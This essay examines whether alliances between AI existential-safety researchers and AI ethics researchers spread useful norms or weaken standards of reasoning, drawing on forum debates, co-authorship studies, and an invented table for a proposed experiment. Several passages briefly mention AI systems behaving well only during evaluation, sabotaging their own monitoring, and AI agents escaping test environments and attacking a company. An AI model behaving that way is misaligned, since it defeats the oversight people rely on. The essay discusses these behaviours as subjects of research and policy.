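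Model cards also have older precedents. Mitchell and colleagues took inspiration from the datasheets that come with electronic components, and from crash tests, which used female dummies only after researchers discovered that women were suffering more serious head injuries in side impacts. They also mention a 1998 US Food and Drug Administration requirement to break down drug trial results by age, race and gender. Any safety researcher could have borrowed from the same industries, so AI companies might still have published reports on dangerous capabilities under another name if nobody had invented model cards.

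Some norms spread the other way, from work on existential safety to ordinary products. The team that tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center later became METR, which tested Opus 5.5 before its release. Anthropic now uses its alignment test results to sell the model, telling customers that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. The inventors of such tests were thinking about loss of control, but the tests also help customers whose files an agent might delete.

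The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the agency to demand documents and testimony from executives about conduct related to the recent breaches. The FTC is therefore using powers created for everyday harms on incidents that bear on loss of control. Those powers existed long before anyone studied chatbots, so the case supports building general institutions more than it supports research on bias. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also warned companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

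### What would show that a norm had carried over

Researchers could show that a later rule came from an earlier one through fairly ordinary historical work, such as checking citations, drafts and meeting records and interviewing the people who wrote the later rule. They could also trace the careers of the people involved. If the staff who wrote a company's first bias reports went on to design its tests for sabotage, and could explain what they had reused, that would be much better evidence than two reports with similar headings.

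They would then need to find a decision that the norm affected. The most convincing record would show what a company planned to do, which test result or publication requirement changed the plan, and what the company did instead. OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra provides most of this, but it doesn't link the decision to an earlier norm about present-day harms. Model cards have that link but no comparable decision. A case with both would support Critch's argument far more than a dozen more examples of either.

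The hardest part is working out what would have happened without the earlier norm. Researchers could compare companies that published detailed model cards early with companies that didn't, and see which later reported more about dangerous capabilities. The comparison should control for company size, since large companies can afford more of both kinds of report, and for motive. Anthropic's founders were already worried about catastrophic risk and would probably have assessed it even if nobody had reported on bias. A better test would be a company that had shown no such concern but extended its bias reporting to loss of control because its staff were used to disclosure.

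The accord's signatories will soon name their auditors. Outsiders can then check whether any of the auditors learned the work on hiring software, and whether they ask for powers that New York's auditors lacked. The first audit that finds a serious fault will be even more informative, because the company will have to choose between fixing the fault and releasing the model on time.

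## Whether alliances with AI ethics researchers weaken standards of reasoning

A law that gives auditors real powers needs political support, and people who worry about existential risk are probably too few to provide it alone. In his 2022 post, Casper urged them to ally with people who work on present-day harms, especially to influence how governments deal with AI. Critics of AI safety had become more numerous and prominent. He thought many of them belonged on the same side as the safety community, since both groups wanted AI to go well and had many of the same opponents. He had also met sympathetic outsiders who hesitated to get involved because they felt the safety community dismissed them.

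Casper saw "virtually no downside" to being more popular. He also thought neglect of present-day problems was causing much more backlash against alignment than the overcautious products that worried Christiano. He based this mostly on his own conversations.

Some of his readers did worry that an alliance might lower epistemic norms, which are a community's standards for stating beliefs, weighing evidence and voicing disagreement. An alliance would do this only if it made people's beliefs less accurate, led them to hide their real reasons, or stopped them from pointing out errors. Greater politeness wouldn't count, because a reviewer who stops calling mistakes stupid but still points them out has kept the same standard.

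### How an alliance could lower the standard

A commenter under Casper's post complained of social pressure to take "intellectually weak" concerns about AI bias seriously. The commenter expected that assessing these concerns honestly would often isolate people from researchers like Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of effective altruism. Someone responding to a different proposal for a coalition feared that safety researchers would hold back claims their allies in AI ethics might find weird.

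Suppose an allied group publishes a report that accuses a chatbot of bias based on twelve hand-picked conversations. A safety researcher notices that the sample is far too small but says nothing, because both groups will lobby for the same bill next month. Readers may take the silence for approval, and the allied group never learns of its mistake.

The commenter under Casper's post assumed that concerns about bias are weak and didn't name a bad argument. Some of the research on bias is strong, and few claims about superhuman systems have evidence as good as the dialect experiments. Examining arguments about bias more harshly than arguments about extinction is also a failure of epistemic norms.

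Another commenter wanted existential safety researchers to keep their distance from bias researchers, many of whom the technology enthusiasts building AI regard as "annoying scolds and culture warriors". The aim was to win over those enthusiasts, but this would also be an alliance, and researchers who want AI developers' trust have a reason to keep quiet about weak arguments for building AI quickly. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI researcher recalls that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

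People in an alliance may also misstate their motives. Christiano told Casper in a reply that he was happy to help people with present-day goals, learn from them and make friends, but had to be clear about his own priorities. His team at the Alignment Research Center was working on anomaly detection, mainly to catch systems that act as human simulators or behave well only during evaluation. This was not the kind of anomaly detection that self-driving cars need, and he thought those cars had far more pressing problems.

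Reviewers who thought the research was about cars would judge it by the wrong standard, and Christiano expected that trying to satisfy them would push the research in an unhealthy direction. Other people might like the work for reasons he would feel "kind of dishonest" about encouraging. Casper agreed that researchers should be clear about their aims, but he still thought a method for finding hidden misalignment should find other faults as well. They could disagree about this only because Christiano had explained what he was trying to do.

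Standards can also slip if many people join at once without learning them. For example, safety researchers often attach probabilities to their claims, and they might lose the habit if most of their colleagues considered such numbers guesswork. But AI ethics researchers have their own standards, such as consulting the people a system affects, and safety researchers could just as easily be the newcomers who ignore them.

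One recent clash between a newcomer and a safety organisation arose in public outreach and didn't involve AI ethics researchers. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, who had spent decades in television and video, as its director of public engagement. The center parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language. The center could enforce its standards because it employed Sherman, but an organisation has much less control over what its allies say.

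Finally, an alliance may reward people for agreeing. If funders and conference organisers want the two fields to unite, researchers who think the fields are incompatible may get fewer grants and invitations, and some will leave. The remaining researchers will agree more, even though nobody has answered the objections. Roytburg and Miller call the two fields' views "profoundly complementary" after declining to judge the main arguments between the fields. They presented the paper at a conference set up to bring the fields together, where this conclusion was welcome. Nothing suggests that the venue influenced them, and the conclusion may be true, but their co-authorship data can't support it.

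Another participant in the discussion of coalitions argued that identifying one such cost does not show that an alliance is bad for a group's reasoning, because no group knows everything and allies bring knowledge. For example, safety researchers could learn the methods that bias researchers use to expose covert prejudice.

### The charge that the safety community is insular

Many critics doubt that the existential safety community has high standards of reasoning to lose. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, studies this community. According to an announcement by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, it analyses four activities: community-building through careers advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

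Ahmed and colleagues think these activities reinforce each other. A student might read about extinction on a forum, get careers advice from people who share the concern, win a prize that the same circle judges, and then publish a forecast that persuades another student. Ahmed and colleagues also think the community's moral convictions have fused with its claims to knowledge, which now influence companies and governments. The host of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* is blunter, describing a community that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China.

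The AI safety community's ideas spread through forums and prizes, which is a good reason to check its claims with people outside it, but true ideas can spread that way too. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine the AI ethics community in depth, so we can't tell from their work which community reasons better.

An article in Transformer reports that safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends, former colleagues and partners at the companies whose models they assess. Much of the funding comes from donors connected to effective altruism. One of them, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI, and is also Transformer's main funder. The article warns that people in such a bubble may mistake groupthink for truth.

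It also gives an example of how the bubble may harm research. Some language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream academic conferences and so "rediscover" existing methods. Another group of researchers compares work on scheming AI to studies of ape language 50 years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. These critics take the risk of scheming seriously, which is why they want better evidence of it.

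Some insiders share the concern. Interviewers for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked experts what big mistakes the safety community had made. Transformer, apparently referring to the same interviews, reported that the 17 experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. Daniel Filan, one of the 17, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three largest oil companies, one might suspect something was going wrong.

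A doctoral student in AI safety has argued to effective altruists that the remedy is peer review. Experts from outside an author's circle can prevent publication, so the author has to take their objections seriously. Forum commenters don't have this power, and hardly anyone reads to the end of an argument that runs to six levels of replies. The student described how a weak claim could become accepted. Somebody publishes an intuitive argument, and readers call it worth looking into. After enough people have repeated this, the claim seems plausible, and researchers start projects that assume it is true.

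The student's example was the belief that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably kill everyone. Peer-reviewed work had defended a similar claim about reinforcement learning, but the student knew of none defending the claim about imitation. In response to the objection that reviewers would have stopped research on existential risk at the outset, the student said that researchers can investigate a surprising claim long before governments or funders accept it.

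The argument is less convincing where its main reason for trusting peer review is that most academics do. Transformer points out that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that overworked computer science reviewers increasingly hand their reviewing to ChatGPT. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, compares three months in frontier AI to three years elsewhere.

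Still, an alliance could help by supplying reviewers who don't already believe in existential risk. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that AI ethics has two large peer-reviewed conferences, whereas they found none devoted exclusively to AI safety. Reviewers from AI ethics would raise standards if they judged the arguments on their merits, but not if they rejected every paper on existential risk or approved weak ones to avoid conflict.

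### The distraction argument

Many AI ethics scholars have their own objection to an alliance. They argue that work on existential risk takes limited talent, money and attention away from harms that AI is already causing. These harms fall most heavily on people with little power, who must wait for help until somebody has dealt with a danger that may never arrive. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice".

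The argument is also about who gets to decide which risks matter. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy people in the global North of minimising future suffering while ignoring suffering that exists now. It adds that the usual discussion of immediate harms also overlooks much of what happens in the global South. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a complaint by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two critics of the AI industry, that talk of extinction suits technology companies. A company that warns about a future superintelligence advertises how powerful its products are, and may face fewer questions about what they do now.

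An alliance could lower standards of reasoning among AI ethics researchers. Wrongful decisions by hiring software are documented, while human extinction caused by AI is a conjecture. A joint statement that lists both as "risks of AI" might treat them as equally well established. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about extinction with serious discussion of "actual risks".

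Existential safety researchers can answer that the absence of a past extinction is poor evidence about systems nobody has built yet, and that people can state their uncertainty. The distinction between actual and speculative risks is also less sharp than it was in 2023, because AI agents have since escaped from test environments and attacked a company. These incidents were still far less severe than extinction, so ethics scholars can reasonably ask their allies to distinguish claims about such incidents from claims about extinction.

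Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test part of the claim that existential risk draws attention from present harms. Some participants read five headlines about existential risk. Others read headlines about immediate harms or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated various risks.

In the first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment.

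The results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias. But the distraction argument is mainly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A foundation could move its whole budget from bias to extinction risk without any change in public opinion.

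### What the studies of published research can show

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stay within one field, which makes the fields look more separate than their other figures do. Of the ties involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, so more than a quarter reached outside the field. The figure for ethics was 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because a tie between the fields counts in both fields' figures but only once in the total. The three percentages are consistent if there are about 2.8 ties within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every tie between the fields, since 4.9 out of 5.9 is about 83%.

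The paper's abstract also states that 5% of papers make more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results give this kind of figure for authors instead. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers, and 88.1% of those chains passed through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels in the same network, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect almost everyone in this network, so very little of the concentration is due to the split between the fields.

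A different measure gives better evidence of a split. 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were assigned at random.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what the fields study. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 organisations. One of them read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk. Some papers from each field turned out to fit the other field's categories, and this revealed seven shared concerns:

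- models whose decisions people can't interpret or explain
- systems whose requirements or abilities their developers have misunderstood
- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- inadequate governance
- too little information about training data
- changes in data after training
- malicious use

AI ethics and AI safety researchers often approach the same topics differently. On governance, for example, ethics researchers mainly want to establish who is liable for harm, while safety researchers more often focus on whether systems are technically reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the wording of titles and abstracts in the two fields had become more alike, with safety papers moving towards ethics papers. They suggest that this could be because the fields share ideas or because researchers in both now use AI to help them write.

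Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways people deal with the tension between AI safety and AI ethics. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side. In disengagement, they avoid the disagreement, often in the name of neutrality. In compartmentalised coexistence, they attend the same conferences but keep to separate sessions and don't ask each other hard questions. In critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour, people set out where they disagree and cooperate on shared problems, for instance through structured debates or joint tests of a model.

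The fear that allies will keep quiet about weak arguments applies mostly to coexistence, which can look like a successful alliance from the outside. Confrontation at least produces criticism, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that its radical forms often turn into personal attacks and crowd out people with mixed or uncertain views. Critical bridging would be best for epistemic norms, but its definition already includes good faith and open disagreement, and people who attempt it may end up in polite coexistence instead.

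None of these studies measured epistemic norms, so they can't show whether an alliance would raise or lower anyone's standards of reasoning. In Roytburg and Miller's network, a careless paper by authors from both fields counts the same as a careful one. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately left the study of the communities themselves to anthropologists and sociologists. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public rather than researchers.

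### A study that could test the worry

A direct test would compare researchers who join an alliance with similar researchers who don't. Suppose a funder offers a year of joint projects between safety and ethics researchers, receives twice as many suitable applications as it has places, and fills the places by lottery. Those who get places and those who don't should then differ only by chance at the start.

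Before and after the year, participants would review short papers containing errors that outside experts had planted. Some papers would reach conclusions that safety researchers like, and others conclusions that ethics researchers like. Participants would first list the errors anonymously, then write a signed review that the other field would read. The number of errors they listed anonymously but left out of the signed review would measure how much criticism they kept to themselves. The table gives invented results.

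| Group | Errors found anonymously | Errors mentioned in signed reviews | Errors kept quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen, before | 60% | 55% | 5% |
| Chosen, after | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Not chosen, before | 60% | 55% | 5% |
| Not chosen, after | 62% | 56% | 6% |

The chosen researchers' ability to find errors rose by 10 percentage points, compared with 2 for the others, so the alliance added 8. The share of errors they kept quiet about rose by 15 points, compared with 1 for the others, so the alliance added 14. In this example, collaboration made people better at recognising bad arguments but less willing to mention them. A study would need anonymous answers to detect the improvement and signed reviews to detect the reluctance to speak up.

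The same study could check for misstated motives by comparing the aims researchers state in public grant applications with those they state in confidential interviews. Participants could also give probabilities for events that will soon be settled, to test whether their calibration gets worse. A third group should spend the year working with AI companies, since this comparison is needed to tell whether an alliance with ethics researchers is worse than the one many safety researchers already have with those companies.

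The results would apply mainly to people who wanted to collaborate, and a year may be too short for standards to change. Participants might suspect that the papers contained planted errors and review them more carefully than usual. Even so, a result from a few hundred researchers would be much better evidence than anything now available.

### Sharing problems, institutions or a political campaign

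The risk also depends on what the allies share. The table is a judgement based on the mechanisms above.

| What the groups share | Example | Main risk to standards | What could limit the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research problems | Testing whether a model's explanations are faithful | Researchers misdescribe their aims to win support | Stating each group's aims in the paper |
| Institutions | A conference with reviewers from both fields | Reviewers go easy on allies or apply the wrong standard | Anonymous review and published criteria |
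| A political campaign | Lobbying for outside audits | Members keep quiet about each other's weak arguments | One narrow demand, with separate reasons |

Sharing research problems is the safest form of alliance, because other people can check a result whatever the motives of the team that produced it. Roytburg and Miller propose a benchmark that would require a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. Such a benchmark should still report the two scores separately, so that a high fairness score can't hide poor resistance to jailbreaks.

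Shared institutions affect more people, for better or worse. Reviewers from another field may notice assumptions that an author's friends all share. But Roytburg and Miller also want conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, which could reward agreement. A researcher who thinks the other field is badly mistaken may not find anyone in it willing to co-author that criticism. A conference could avoid this by inviting critical papers from single authors and publishing replies to them.

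A political campaign puts the most pressure on people to stay quiet, because its members want to look united. Activists interviewed by Transformer argue that it also has the most to offer, because parents, workers and people who live near data centres can pressure companies in ways that a small group of experts can't. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a movement would drop existential risk from its demands and waste experts' credibility. A 2025 poll found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI, which supports his fear but also suggests that people campaigning on the issue would struggle without allies.

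Campaigners can support the same law for different reasons. One group could support independent audits because hiring software discriminates and another because a model might sabotage its own monitoring, and each could publish its own reasons. This works only if one law would serve both purposes. Christiano told Casper that suitable rules for catastrophic risk would be extremely different from rules for discrimination, so the groups would have to argue about the details before agreeing on a bill.

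A coalition with AI ethics researchers could protect its members' standards of reasoning by agreeing in advance that any member may publicly correct a false claim, even one that helps the campaign. The agreement would matter most shortly before a vote, when a correction could lose the coalition support.
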